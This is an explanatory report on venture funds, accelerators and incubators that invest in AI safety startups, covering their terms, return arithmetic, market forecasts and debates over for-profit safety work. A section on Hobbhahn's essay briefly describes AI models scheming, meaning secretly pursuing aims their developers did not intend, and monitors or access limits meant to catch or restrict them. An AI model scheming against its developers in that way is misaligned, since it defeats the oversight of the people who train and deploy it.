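# Safety-focused venture funds and incubators and their case for AI safety startups

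## Who the funds and incubators are and how they invest

An AI safety startup is a young for-profit company that sells a product intended to reduce harm from AI systems. It might test models before release, build tamper-proof casing for AI hardware, or insure businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf. Much of this work is called AI assurance, which covers products and services that test, monitor, secure, certify or insure AI systems so that others can rely on them. Philanthropists and the large AI companies have long paid for most work on AI safety. A small group of investors now treats some of it as a business, hoping both to make AI less dangerous and to earn a return.

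This section covers six organisations. Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures and the Safe AI Fund are venture funds, Seldon is an accelerator, and Catalyze Impact is an incubator. Entrepreneurs First is a London investor that launched a programme for founders of defensive technology in 2024. All but Lionheart entered this field in 2023 or later.

### How early investors buy in

A venture fund gathers money from outside investors, or sometimes from one rich founder, and buys small stakes in many young companies. It gets paid years later, when a larger firm buys one of those companies or the company lists on a stock exchange. An accelerator gives existing companies money, advice and introductions over a fixed number of months, usually in exchange for shares. An incubator starts earlier, with people who may not yet have a company or a co-founder.

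A three-person company with no revenue is hard to value, so investors and founders often postpone agreeing on a valuation. They usually do this with a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which the accelerator Y Combinator introduced in late 2013, according to its *Download the Safe*. The investor pays now, and the money converts into shares when the company next sells shares at an agreed price (a "priced round"). Most SAFEs have a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the money converts. If the company is worth more than the cap by then, the investor still gets shares as though it were worth only the cap.

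The cap therefore sets the investor's minimum share, which on the current forms is the investment divided by the cap. In an example from Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, 500,000 dollars at a cap of 5.5 million buys about 9%. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), these "post-money" forms measure the share after counting all the SAFE money but before the new money in the priced round. The new investors then dilute everyone, including SAFE holders. Y Combinator's *SAFE User Guide* warns founders that the SAFE holder may get a larger share than estimated if the round is priced below the cap.

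Several companies in this field are public benefit corporations, which are US for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but they can still decide in the shareholders' favor.

### The venture funds

Juniper Ventures, in San Francisco, invests only in AI assurance. It launched its first fund in 2024 and has since opened a second. Its founders are Nick Fitz, who co-founded Momentum, a donor-engagement business that the software company Virtuous bought in 2025, and Griff Bohm, who has started three businesses and sold two. These details come from *Juniper Ventures*, a page where MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises a mentoring stream that Juniper runs. Juniper takes a broad view of assurance there. The companies it wants include ones working on model evaluations, security audits,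 insurance and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but also energy and physical networking. The page does not explain why an energy company would count as a safety company.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, is an unusual backer of the second fund. It committed 2.5 million dollars after six months of joint work with Juniper, but did not announce a total for the fund. DNV sells assurance and wants to extend that business to AI. Fund II's first three investments were Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of humans and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI for people and organisations with sensitive data. NFX's *Investing Profile* of Fitz, an entry in an investor directory, lists his cheques as between 100,000 and 1.5 million dollars, with a preferred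 size of 500,000.

Lionheart Ventures is the least typical of the three funds. It divides its attention between AI and what it calls frontier mental health, which includes psychedelic medicine and devices that stimulate the nervous system. Its home page, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures Official Website*, connects the two by saying that poor mental health damages people's collective ability to make wise decisions. Its founder, David Langer, ran the catering company Zesty until Square bought it in 2018, according to his biography in Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures Team Page*. Lionheart is also older than the other two funds. St Anne's College's *Lionheart Ventures*, an internship notice from Langer's old Oxford college, quotes a student who worked there in 2022. The trade press gives one figure for the firm's size, in the headline of Venture Capital Journal's *Lionheart Ventures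 raises $10m for Fund II, target size unknown*.

Lionheart's best-known holding is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures Portfolio* preserves a March 2026 copy of the firm's portfolio page, which lists Anthropic under "current investments" without giving the size of the stake. The page also lists a scooter-hire company and an astrology app. Anthropic is a poor fit for the label "AI safety startup" because it builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and people who worry about AI risk disagree over whether that reduces or increases the danger. Even a large profit on Anthropic would be weak evidence that a company can support itself by selling safety products.

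Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund makes nearly every company the same offer. Ralston joined Y Combinator as a partner in 2011 and was its president from 2019 to 2022. He launched the fund in 2025 with his own money, and by late August 2026 it had invested in nearly 30 companies, according to TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026). The standard terms are $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, according to *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board. Founders also get weekly office hours with Ralston and introductions to larger investors. McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, adds that Ralston coaches founders on applying to Y Combinator, and that he declined to disclose the fund's size or backers at launch. McKay sees the fund as a step towards an accelerator or a first large round, which seems right given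 the size of the investment.

Ralston's launch post, *Accelerating Safely*, asked for companies working on information security, model interpretability, superhuman forecasting tools, early warning of new pathogens, and better ways to negotiate treaties. His opinion piece *How profits can drive AI safety* mentions three of the resulting investments. Lucid Computing offers cryptographic proof of where in the world an AI computation takes place. The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents. Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses against digital attacks, which is useful but far from the catastrophic risks that the fund has since given more weight.

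### The incubators and the accelerator

Unlike the rest, Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit. By 2023 Alexandra Bos and two colleagues, Kay Kozaronek and Gábor Szórád, were raising money for it. They argued in their funding proposal that AI safety had more able researchers than jobs, that existing organisations were growing too slowly to hire them, and that new organisations would hire them. They wanted $635,000 to put up to 20 people through a three-month programme, one month online and two in London. By the spring of 2024 they had raised about $130,000 and planned an adjusted version of the programme.

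The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025. It drew more than 200 applicants and produced 11 organisations, according to Catalyze Impact. Founders could choose their own legal form, and most did not form companies. At least three of the 11 organisations in Catalyze Impact's published cohort list were for-profit, including TamperSec, which makes a secure enclosure for AI hardware. Most of the others were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits.

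Catalyze Impact set up a circle of donors who can each give $15,000 or more a year, and who typically provide $50,000 to $300,000 to a new nonprofit. Companies can seek funding from a separate network of investors with at least $20,000 a year to invest. Neither group has to fund anything in a given round. By March 2026 Catalyze counted about 15 organisations in all. Its programme page, copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, now emphasises individual support with a stipend, although six months earlier Catalyze had planned to run several programmes a year.

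Entrepreneurs First also starts with individuals, but takes shares in exchange. Its co-founder Matt Clifford advised the British government on creating the AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a small London cohort on def/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology that protects against threats as an alternative to restricting dangerous technology. The programme covered pandemics and cybercrime as well as AI. For example, Clifford was looking for tools that would help a world with billions of AI agents go well, or preserve a shared sense of reality amid false information.

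The cohort began in September 2024 on the firm's usual terms. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea, and in exchange Entrepreneurs First got an option to invest. If it invested, it paid 125,000 dollars for 8% of the company and put in another 125,000 on an MFN ("most favoured nation") SAFE, which has no cap of its own but lets its holder adopt the better terms of a SAFE the company signs later. The companies then spent another 12 weeks preparing to raise funds. Clifford also left room for a very few teams that already had a company, which got the investment at the start.

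The first $125,000 comes at a company valuation of about $1.6 million, compared with the Safe AI Fund's cap of $10 million, so founders give up far more equity per dollar. However, most of them have nothing to sell when they accept the stipend.

Seldon Labs is an accelerator in San Francisco and a public benefit corporation. It was founded by Finn Metz, who comes from venture capital and private equity, and Esben Kran, who had earlier founded the research organisation Apart Research. The first batch, in 2025, included Lucid Computing, Workshop Labs and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. Kran says that Seldon helped its companies re-incorporate as public benefit corporations and write the safety mission into their legal registration. Seldon planned the second batch for January to April 2026, with five to ten teams working in person. *Request For Startups,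 AI Security*, a listing for that batch, mentions investments of up to 500,000 dollars per company and a preference for very technical founders, especially people who have left OpenAI or Anthropic. The products it lists range from formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) to controls on computing power. An earlier Seldon web page, apparently a draft, titled *Build the Future of AI Safety*, promised each company in the first batch between 500,000 and 1 million dollars, so the terms may have changed more than once.

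Seldon reported receiving 53,000 dollars over 12 months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, plus money from private investors. It also raised money through Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, where backers bought a SAFE in Seldon itself and any return goes to their Manifund balance. Funding ten teams at the full 500,000 dollars each would cost 5 million, so either private investors supply far more than the grants do or most teams get well under the maximum.

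### What a one per cent stake has to earn

This example uses the Safe AI Fund's terms, but all the outcomes that follow are invented. A $100,000 SAFE at a $10 million cap buys 1% of the company (100,000 / 10,000,000), assuming the cap is post-money. The fund's published terms don't specify this, but a post-money cap is likely because Y Combinator's former president runs the fund and Y Combinator's standard forms are now all post-money.

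Later funding rounds dilute that 1%. If new investors buy 20% of the company in its first priced round, the fund's share drops to 0.8%. After two more rounds that each sell 20%, it is about 0.5%.

Now suppose the fund makes 30 such investments, 3 million dollars in total, and 29 of the companies fail and return nothing. The last one has to cover everything:

3 million / 0.005 = 600 million dollars.

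If a fund owns half a per cent of a company, the company must sell for 600 million dollars for the fund to get its 3 million back, and for 1.8 billion to triple that money. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised 150 million dollars at a valuation of 1.25 billion, which would make a half per cent stake worth 6.25 million on paper. The fund would receive that amount only if it could sell its stake at that valuation, and companies of that size are rare in any field.

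Assuming that 29 companies fail completely is harsh, but the fund can lose money even if more of them succeed. If ten of the 30 become sound businesses and sell for 20 million dollars each, and the other 20 return nothing, the fund gets 100,000 dollars from each sale, or 1 million altogether, and loses two thirds of its money. A firm that audits hospital AI systems and sells for 20 million might be good for safety, but it would return only what the fund invested in it. Venture funds therefore look for companies that could become enormous and turn down many that would merely do well.

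The size of the sale an investor needs depends heavily on the terms. An investor with Entrepreneurs First's 8%, halved to 4% in the same way, would need a single sale of about 94 million dollars to recover 30 cheques of 125,000 dollars (leaving out the stipends and the second SAFE), while donors in Catalyze's circle don't need a sale.

### Ties between the funds

The people involved in these organisations are closely connected. Fitz of Juniper advises Seldon, and Seldon's co-founder, Kran, is also platform partner at Juniper. Ralston is among the guests at Seldon's founder dinners, according to *Inside Seldon Lab*, an event notice from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation in the field. Juniper mentors fellows at MATS, whose co-director, Ryan Kidd, was an early member of Catalyze's advisory board. Founders at Catalyze can put questions to the chief executive of Goodfire and the chief operating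 officer of Apollo Research, in which Juniper has invested.

The portfolios also overlap. Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs both went through Seldon's first batch. Lucid Computing also has money from the Safe AI Fund, and Workshop Labs later became one of Juniper's first Fund II investments, which connects Kran to it through both Seldon and Juniper. TamperSec had support from Catalyze, Entrepreneurs First and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports Seldon. Superscout's directory entry *saif vc* lists Goodfire in the Safe AI Fund's portfolio, and Juniper cites Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company to MATS fellows as examples of the kind of company they might build. Lionheart has the fewest visible links to the others.

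Safety-focused funds and incubators share deals and advice, as investors in any young field do, and a founder with one sympathetic backer benefits from being introduced to the next. But when three of them back the same company, their support may be closer to one judgement than to three. It is also hard to tell whose help, if any, was decisive for a company that several of them supported.

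## The investors' case that safety can be profitable and useful

The people who run these funds and programmes give several reasons for expecting safety to make money, but the reasons don't all apply to the same companies. These investors use "safety" to cover both tools that help a bank trust its chatbot and protection against engineered viruses, and a company that sells the first may do nothing about the second.

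### Trust

Ralston argues that people freely adopt a risky technology once it is safe enough that they stop thinking about the danger. An estimated five billion passengers board aircraft in a year, he writes, and they do so without worrying because the industry spent decades making flight routine. He thinks cybersecurity, which he describes as a 300-billion-dollar industry, is a closer parallel to AI. In his view, cybersecurity enabled the internet economy instead of slowing it down, because companies can only innovate at scale when others trust their systems. He is addressing people in Silicon Valley who see safety as opposed to progress, and he hopes profits will change their minds.

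Other organisations make similar claims. Kaare Helle, who runs venture investments at DNV, calls assurance essential for using AI in safety-critical settings. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* cites a 2025 survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the British government, presents driverless cars as a warning because 93% of Americans have concerns about them, with safety the top concern.

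But distrust has not slowed AI much so far. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. AI agents are the exception, with adoption below 10% in nearly all business functions. Ralston's argument looks most plausible for agents, because one that can spend a company's money could do more damage than a chatbot. Businesses may also be holding back because the agents they tried in 2025 didn't work well enough.

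Ralston's two comparisons also differ in who pays for safety and why. Regulators have to certify an airliner before it carries passengers, so airlines and manufacturers can't avoid the expense. Companies buy much of their cybersecurity voluntarily because a company that gets hacked bears a good part of the loss. The trust argument is therefore strongest for harms that the buyer would suffer.

### Scale

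In 2024 Esben Kran, who later co-founded Seldon, published *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He compared more than $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, a ratio of 268 to 1. He proposed closing the gap by selling safer deployment, tools for interpreting and monitoring models, better alignment with what users want, and defences against AI-enabled attacks.

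A commenter objected that the 67 billion already included a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring. Kran agreed completely and said his main point was that the AI safety field underuses commercial markets. But if AI companies already give reliability and security healthy attention, as he put it, a startup selling those things adds less than the ratio suggests.

Both of Kran's numbers are now out of date. Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI at 344.7 billion dollars in 2025, or 581.7 billion including acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. That year, the 13 philanthropic funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly 566 million dollars, which makes about 600 dollars of private AI investment for each philanthropic dollar. This ratio is only a rough update, because the sources count different things from Kran's and the bulletin leaves out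 what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Philanthropy is also growing quickly, and a founder who could find no charitable money in 2024 may well find some now. The same funders expect to give about 1.85 billion dollars in 2026, although this total counts some money twice, and the largest entry, a billion dollars from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is for catastrophic risks generally. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to propose new AI safety organisations, with funding that starts at 200,000 dollars, twice the Safe AI Fund's standard cheque, and can exceed 200 million. Coefficient also invests in companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect.

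Private capital has several advantages over grants. Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, an essay for BlueDot Impact, note that a single AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised 180 million dollars in one round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. A company whose investor loses interest can approach many others, while a nonprofit depends on a handful of grantmakers. Companies can also offer early employees shares. *There should be more alignment driven startups*, an EA Forum post, adds that successful companies produce people with the money and skill to fund later projects.

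Something like this has already happened with Anthropic, whose executives favour Coefficient Giving, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. However, Anthropic grew by selling AI models, and no company that sells only safety products has yet produced comparable donors.

In an appendix to his post, Kran advised founders to take investment late to keep control of their companies, and reminded them that investors invest for profit.

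### Feedback from customers

Mawby and Landes call revenue "a reality check". They argue that a research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers that its work matters, even if nobody uses the results. A company with a useless product runs out of money and fails visibly.

The investors also think companies learn things that outside researchers can't. A request to an AI application passes through filters, routing software and monitoring tools before and after it reaches the model, any of which can catch a problem. A company that sells one of these tools sees how AI fails in ordinary use.

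But a sale only shows that a customer wanted the product. If a business buys an audit because a client wants a certificate, and the client accepts any certificate, a cheap audit that misses serious faults will do just as well as a thorough one. The rare failures that worry many people in AI safety most are a harder problem, because revenue is poor feedback about them. If an AI agent leaks customer data every month, the buyer soon learns whether a monitoring tool catches it, so revenue is good feedback about common failures like this. If the tool is meant to stop something that might happen once in 20 years, a useless version will look the same as a good one in almost every year.

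The historical examples in the BlueDot essay have a related weakness. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt, and WhatsApp brought end-to-end encryption to billions of people, which shows that a company with a strong market position can spread a safety feature quickly. But neither company's main business was safety. Cloudflare is a better precedent for a startup, since it began by speeding up the delivery of web pages and gradually became part of the internet's security.

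### Defence

Clifford is more concerned with danger than with adoption. Society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. Clifford chose to work on defences when he returned to Entrepreneurs First from government work. He calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", regardless of one's views on regulation.

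Clifford draws on a passage he quotes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin says that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some can offset the harm that others do. He thinks the world puts too much effort into some directions and too little into others, so people have to choose deliberately.

Buterin's view that defence must be chosen deliberately implies that the market doesn't already reward it enough, so an investor who agrees with him still has to say who will pay for it. Clifford's list of problems suggests that the customer will often be a government. He asks, for example, what tools governments will need against terrorists with much stronger cyber capabilities, and what could detect the next pandemic. Governments can pay for protection that benefits everyone, which private customers rarely do, but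 a startup that depends on government contracts needs enough money to wait for one.

"Close to a free lunch" also seems too strong. One of Clifford's examples is missile defence. He writes that with better defences, Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages. Yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because defences on one side gave the other a reason to build more missiles. Some defensive AI has a similar problem, since software that finds security holes for a company to fix could also find them for an attacker. Early warning of a new pathogen is much harder to turn into a weapon, so the argument is stronger for some of these companies than for others.

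### Products that could also make AGI safer

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, asks whether a product can sell widely today and also reduce the risks from much more capable AI. He wrote it to accompany Apollo's move from nonprofit sponsorship to a public benefit corporation, so he is also defending his own decision. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer.

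Hobbhahn's answer depends on two kinds of transfer, one of which is from today's AI to later AI. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems, built on the same transformer design and trained with far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If so, much of what companies learn from testing and monitoring current agents will still apply. He calls this a "very load-bearing assumption". He says his argument should not convince someone who thinks AGI safety mostly needs new theory, and he thinks the case is less clear for superintelligence.

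The other transfer is from one problem to another. Businesses want to stop AI systems leaking private information. AI developers need to know whether a model used inside the company is scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Hobbhahn accepts that such problems differ in many ways, but he sees two situations in which work on one helps with the other. Sometimes both need the same method, such as a well-calibrated monitoring system, which can look for leaks or for scheming. In other cases the ordinary solution also works on the unusual problem. For example, strict limits on file access protect a company from a dishonest employee and would also restrict a misaligned AI.

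If both transfers hold, customers pay for work that makes later systems safer, and their complaints improve it faster than research alone would. Their money would also help pay for computing power. Hobbhahn expects a group with good automated methods could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for safety work in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average. He also says that building a product is more distracting than helpful if too little transfers.

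Ordinary profit-seeking companies might eventually build the same tools, but Hobbhahn thinks the tools would come too late, because the market still has to be created and the people who understand the risks mostly work at nonprofits or AI labs. He also expects that a company with no view of future risks would follow customer demand into less important work.

He excludes a lot from his argument, including nearly all theoretical research and most work on AI governance. He also says some good safety research could make a modest profit without becoming a business that investors would back. This matters for the venture funds, which need a few very large successes. He is most confident about monitoring AI agents, where he expects broad demand and significant transfer, though he adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

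### How large the market might be

Ralston answers the question of whether companies focused on AI safety can become profitable, enduring businesses with "They must." He argues that safety won't grow enough through philanthropy or regulation alone. This is a good reason to want a market for AI safety, but it isn't evidence that there will be one.

Juniper made the boldest forecast. In its 2024 model, worldwide sales of AI assurance technology grow from 1.6 billion dollars in 2023 to 276 billion in 2030, according to Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways. They use the forecast to estimate that British companies could earn almost 24 billion dollars a year by 2030, but they don't explain how Juniper calculated its total. Juniper raises money to invest in this market, so it has an interest in a high forecast.

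Sales would have to multiply by 172.5 in seven years, or grow by about 109% a year. At that rate, they would reach roughly 14.5 billion in 2026 and 63 billion in 2028, and by 2030 they would nearly equal Ralston's figure for all of cybersecurity.

More recent forecasts for narrower markets are much lower. Gartner (2026) expects businesses to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The research firm Dell'Oro expects "AI systems security" to grow from almost nothing to nearly $8 billion by 2030, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. MarketsandMarkets, another research firm, forecasts that the market for AI trust, risk and security management will be worth $11.6 billion in 2031, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031*.

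| Forecast, in billions of dollars | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper: AI assurance technology | 14.5* | 63* | 276 |
| Gartner: securing AI | 2.8 | 7.7 | none given |
| Dell'Oro: AI systems security | none given | none given | nearly 8 |
| MarketsandMarkets: AI trust, risk and security management | 3.1 | 5.2* | 8.9* |

*Calculated by assuming constant growth between the published figures.*

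Juniper's forecast could still be right despite these numbers, because it covers a much wider category: technology for alignment, security, auditing, risk management and authentication. Gartner counts mainly software that businesses use to protect and control their AI. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways take their definition from Juniper, and their examples include moderation of AI-generated content, watermarks, data centre inspections, and software that tracks the temperature of computer hardware. The list Juniper now gives MATS fellows is even broader and includes energy. Almost any total could be reached if the definition were wide enough.

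Even so, definitions alone can't easily explain the gap. Dell'Oro estimates that all enterprise spending on AI systems will be close to 400 billion dollars in 2030, according to ISE Magazine. Juniper's 276 billion would be 69% of that. The comparison isn't exact, because AI developers and governments would buy some assurance too, but few industries spend close to this share on product safety. Hobbhahn compares AI safety with IT security, which he puts at 5 to 10% of the IT market. The same share of 400 billion would be 20 to 40 billion, well above Dell'Oro's forecast for security and far below Juniper's for assurance. In a shorter version of his essay, Hobbhahn suggests that the market could be a meaningful percentage of the whole economy if AI comes to do most of the work, but that would require much more than current trends in business software.

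British figures show how much estimates of the market's size depend on definitions. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reports that around 524 firms in Britain already generate more than a billion pounds, in a market the government expects to reach 6.5 billion pounds by 2035. A billion pounds is most of what Juniper's model gave for the whole world in 2023, so the government must be counting much that Juniper left out. Yet the government's 2035 forecast is only about a third of the 18 billion pounds that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways thought possible by 2030.

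Investors could do well in a much smaller market than Juniper's. Gartner sees a wave of startups in AI application security and in control over how employees use AI, and expects larger cybersecurity companies to buy many of them. It forecasts that businesses will spend about $1.6 billion on these two areas in 2027. A startup with 5% of that would have revenue of $80 million. For the Safe AI Fund to recover the cost of 30 investments from this company alone, as in the earlier example, a buyer would have to pay $600 million, or 7.5 times revenue. This could happen, but there is room for only a few companies of that size. Gartner expects large existing vendors to keep their lead in the other areas, such as AI governance software.

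### Why customers would pay

Many of these forecasts depend on somebody giving businesses a reason to buy. Mawby and Landes admit that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that, without regulation, companies push risks onto society. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, whose briefing repeats Juniper's forecast, write that most assurance technologies do not yet exist at scale, and that companies hesitate to develop them because they don't know what rules are coming or whether anyone will buy. They ask the British government for £10 million in early grants and £50 million for prizes and other payments on results. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that a range of factors still limit both supply and demand.

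Regulation directly creates customers for safety startups. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks, document serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare such rules to emissions standards, which led to large investments in climate technology. A startup that relies on regulation for customers also faces political risk, because it loses them if a government delays or weakens the rules. Mawby and Landes think startups can influence regulation too, because governments will find it easier to require a safety measure once companies can buy it.

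Liability gives businesses another reason to pay for AI safety. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that in British disputes, a supplier might not escape a specific promise about its AI by arguing that AI is known to be unpredictable. In extreme cases, a supplier with no reasonable grounds for its promise could face allegations of fraud. Evidence from an independent tester could help a supplier in such a dispute. However, courts tend to look past headline results, and tests before deployment often fail to predict how a system performs in use, so a poor test may offer little protection.

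Insurance can turn the risk of a rare, large loss into a regular expense. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss that the company would have to cover. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and an insurer would charge at least that much. If an audit and better controls halve the chance, the insurer can cut the premium by about $100,000, which gives the company a reason to spend up to that amount on safety. The AI Underwriting Company hopes to serve this market with its standards.

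A company has less financial reason to invest in safety when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a one in 10,000 chance each year that its AI will cause $10 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 million a year. The company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $5,000 a year, and without a legal requirement it has little reason to pay more than that for protection. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, but an insurer can't cover a loss larger than its own resources either, and nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction.

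Although Ralston's fund backs companies working on biological threats and data centre security, he says some dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions": misaligned AI that threatens human existence, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and the breakdown of a shared reality. For these he wants public investment, international cooperation, and sustained research into alignment and governance.

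## What critics say and how supporters reply

Most critics of AI safety startups object to for-profit safety work in general, without naming any of these funds or programmes. They usually do so in comment threads on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Two criticisms are more specific, one of the def/acc programme at Entrepreneurs First and the other of the interpretability company Goodfire.

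### Incentives

Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that founders can set up a company but should try a nonprofit first. A nonprofit has to please its funders, which distorts its aims slightly, but the funders usually want to improve the world too. A company has to please customers, who mostly want to improve their own lives, so she thinks for-profits "massively distort" a founder's incentives. A company may raise far more money, but that doesn't help if it spends the money on things that don't make AI safer.

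She makes an exception for founders whose research is expensive and who have already been refused by the few funders able to pay for it, because a company may be their only option. Fewer founders may need this exception now that Coefficient Giving is inviting proposals for new organisations.

Dave Orr, who has worked at companies and with nonprofits' boards and funders, replied that companies learn faster because customers give them feedback, much as Mawby and Landes argue. He thinks most new nonprofits achieve very little, partly because they lack that feedback. A great evaluation for detecting autonomy in AI agents accomplishes nothing if nobody adopts it, and selling it forces its maker to learn how to work with AI companies. Orr thinks this matters most for testing and auditing, and perhaps not much for policy work.

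Woods conceded that profit and impact align more closely in some companies than in others. But she pointed out that a popular evaluation may measure nothing relevant to human extinction, and that customers wouldn't notice. She guessed that the typical AI safety company slightly increases the danger, while the typical nonprofit has no effect on it.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that last guess. Suppose a nonprofit spends $1 million a year, and 80% of its work helps with safety while the rest does nothing. A company spends $10 million, but only 10% of its work helps. The company does more useful work, $1 million worth compared with $800,000. However, it does less good overall than the nonprofit if each of its other $9 million undoes more than about 2.2 cents' worth of useful work (200,000 / 9,000,000). Orr could therefore be right that companies get more done even if Woods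 is right that founders should prefer nonprofits. Neither offered a count of organisations to settle the question.

In *Don't default to nonprofit*, an EA Forum post written with Manifund, Carol gives founders a more useful way to sort the cases, which is to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. Customers pay only for things that a company can withhold from people who don't pay. A company can therefore sell a test report, but not a lower chance of human extinction, because everyone benefits from that. Coefficient Giving warns founders that revenue "won't necessarily track the impact you care about", though it adds that nonprofits lack even that signal.

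Another reply is that fear of lawsuits can make customers care about safety even if they don't care about the world. In April 2026 a LessWrong user argued that financial and legal consequences do more for safety than ethics, citing xAI's chatbot Grok, which had generated an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days. After California's attorney general opened an investigation, xAI added technical restrictions and limited image generation to paying subscribers. Legal pressure changed the company's behaviour, but only after the harm, and critics described part of the change as charging for the abuse. Because it came so late, it is a poor model for preventing a catastrophe that can happen only once.

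### Pressure from investors

A startup that takes venture capital has to please investors as well as customers. When an EA Forum post called for more alignment-driven startups, a commenter worried that founders would copy their funders' appetite for risk. A fund with 30 companies can withstand losing most of them, but a founder who has only one might, to satisfy the fund, abandon a product that would probably do some good for one with a small chance of becoming enormous. The post's defenders agreed that startups might optimise for what appeals to investors.

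In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that a startup could limit its own ambitions by selling someone an option to buy it for a billion dollars. The founders and investors would then gain nothing by making it worth more than that. Another commenter answered that OpenAI had tried to do this by capping its investors' profits, and it hadn't worked. The first commenter thought OpenAI's cap had the opposite effect, because a limit of 100 times the investment still encourages gambles big enough to reach it.

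A lower limit would deter the gambles, but it would also deter most venture funds. In the earlier example, the fund ends up with half a per cent of its one successful company. If that company could never sell for more than a billion dollars, the fund would get at most $5 million back from 30 investments that cost a total of $3 million.

Supporters put more hope in patient investors who care about safety. They admit that venture capitalists often think less far ahead than they should, even for their own profit, but they expect investors who worry about AI risk to think further ahead. This may be true of Juniper or Ralston. But a seed investor's patience doesn't bind later investors, who usually put in much more money. A SAFE also generally gives its holder no vote until it converts.

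That leaves the company's charter. Carol writes that the law does little to make public benefit corporations put the public benefit first, although the status helps shield them from investor pressure. Under Delaware law, which governs many American startups, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a private company can sue its directors for failing to balance the public benefit against profit. Members of the public can't sue, and neither could the Safe AI Fund on its own with a 1% stake. Shareholders can also vote to drop the status.

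Public benefit status seems to do founders little harm in practice. In a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, a founder of Fulcrum Research, a safety startup that is a public benefit corporation, reported that no investor had cared about this when the company raised its seed money. That should reassure founders who fear scaring investors away, but investors would probably care more if they expected the charter to cost them money. Another commenter doubted that the status was necessary, since ordinary companies such as Ben & Jerry's have put principles ahead of profit. Ben & Jerry's is an awkward example, because its co-founder Jerry Greenfield left in 2025, saying that its owner had silenced the company.

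The status has one practical use, since Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to fund for-profits without it. Hobbhahn suggests that founders could delay the choice if funders paid for six months of exploration. The money would become shares if the founders found a real product, or a donation if they didn't. He thinks def/acc, Catalyze and Seldon already come close to this. The arrangement would reduce the pressure to pretend that research is a business, at least until a startup takes on its first investor.

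### The wrong problems

Even if founders keep their incentives under control, what they build may not matter. The LessWrong user who started the 2025 discussion works on Coordinal Research, a project to automate safety research, and had wavered for three years over whether to start a company. People told founders of evaluation companies that they were "doing the homework for the labs" and that none of it would work on superintelligence. They told founders working on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that AI companies would solve the problem anyway and that it wasn't the core of alignment. Sometimes the same person gave the opposite opinion a month later.

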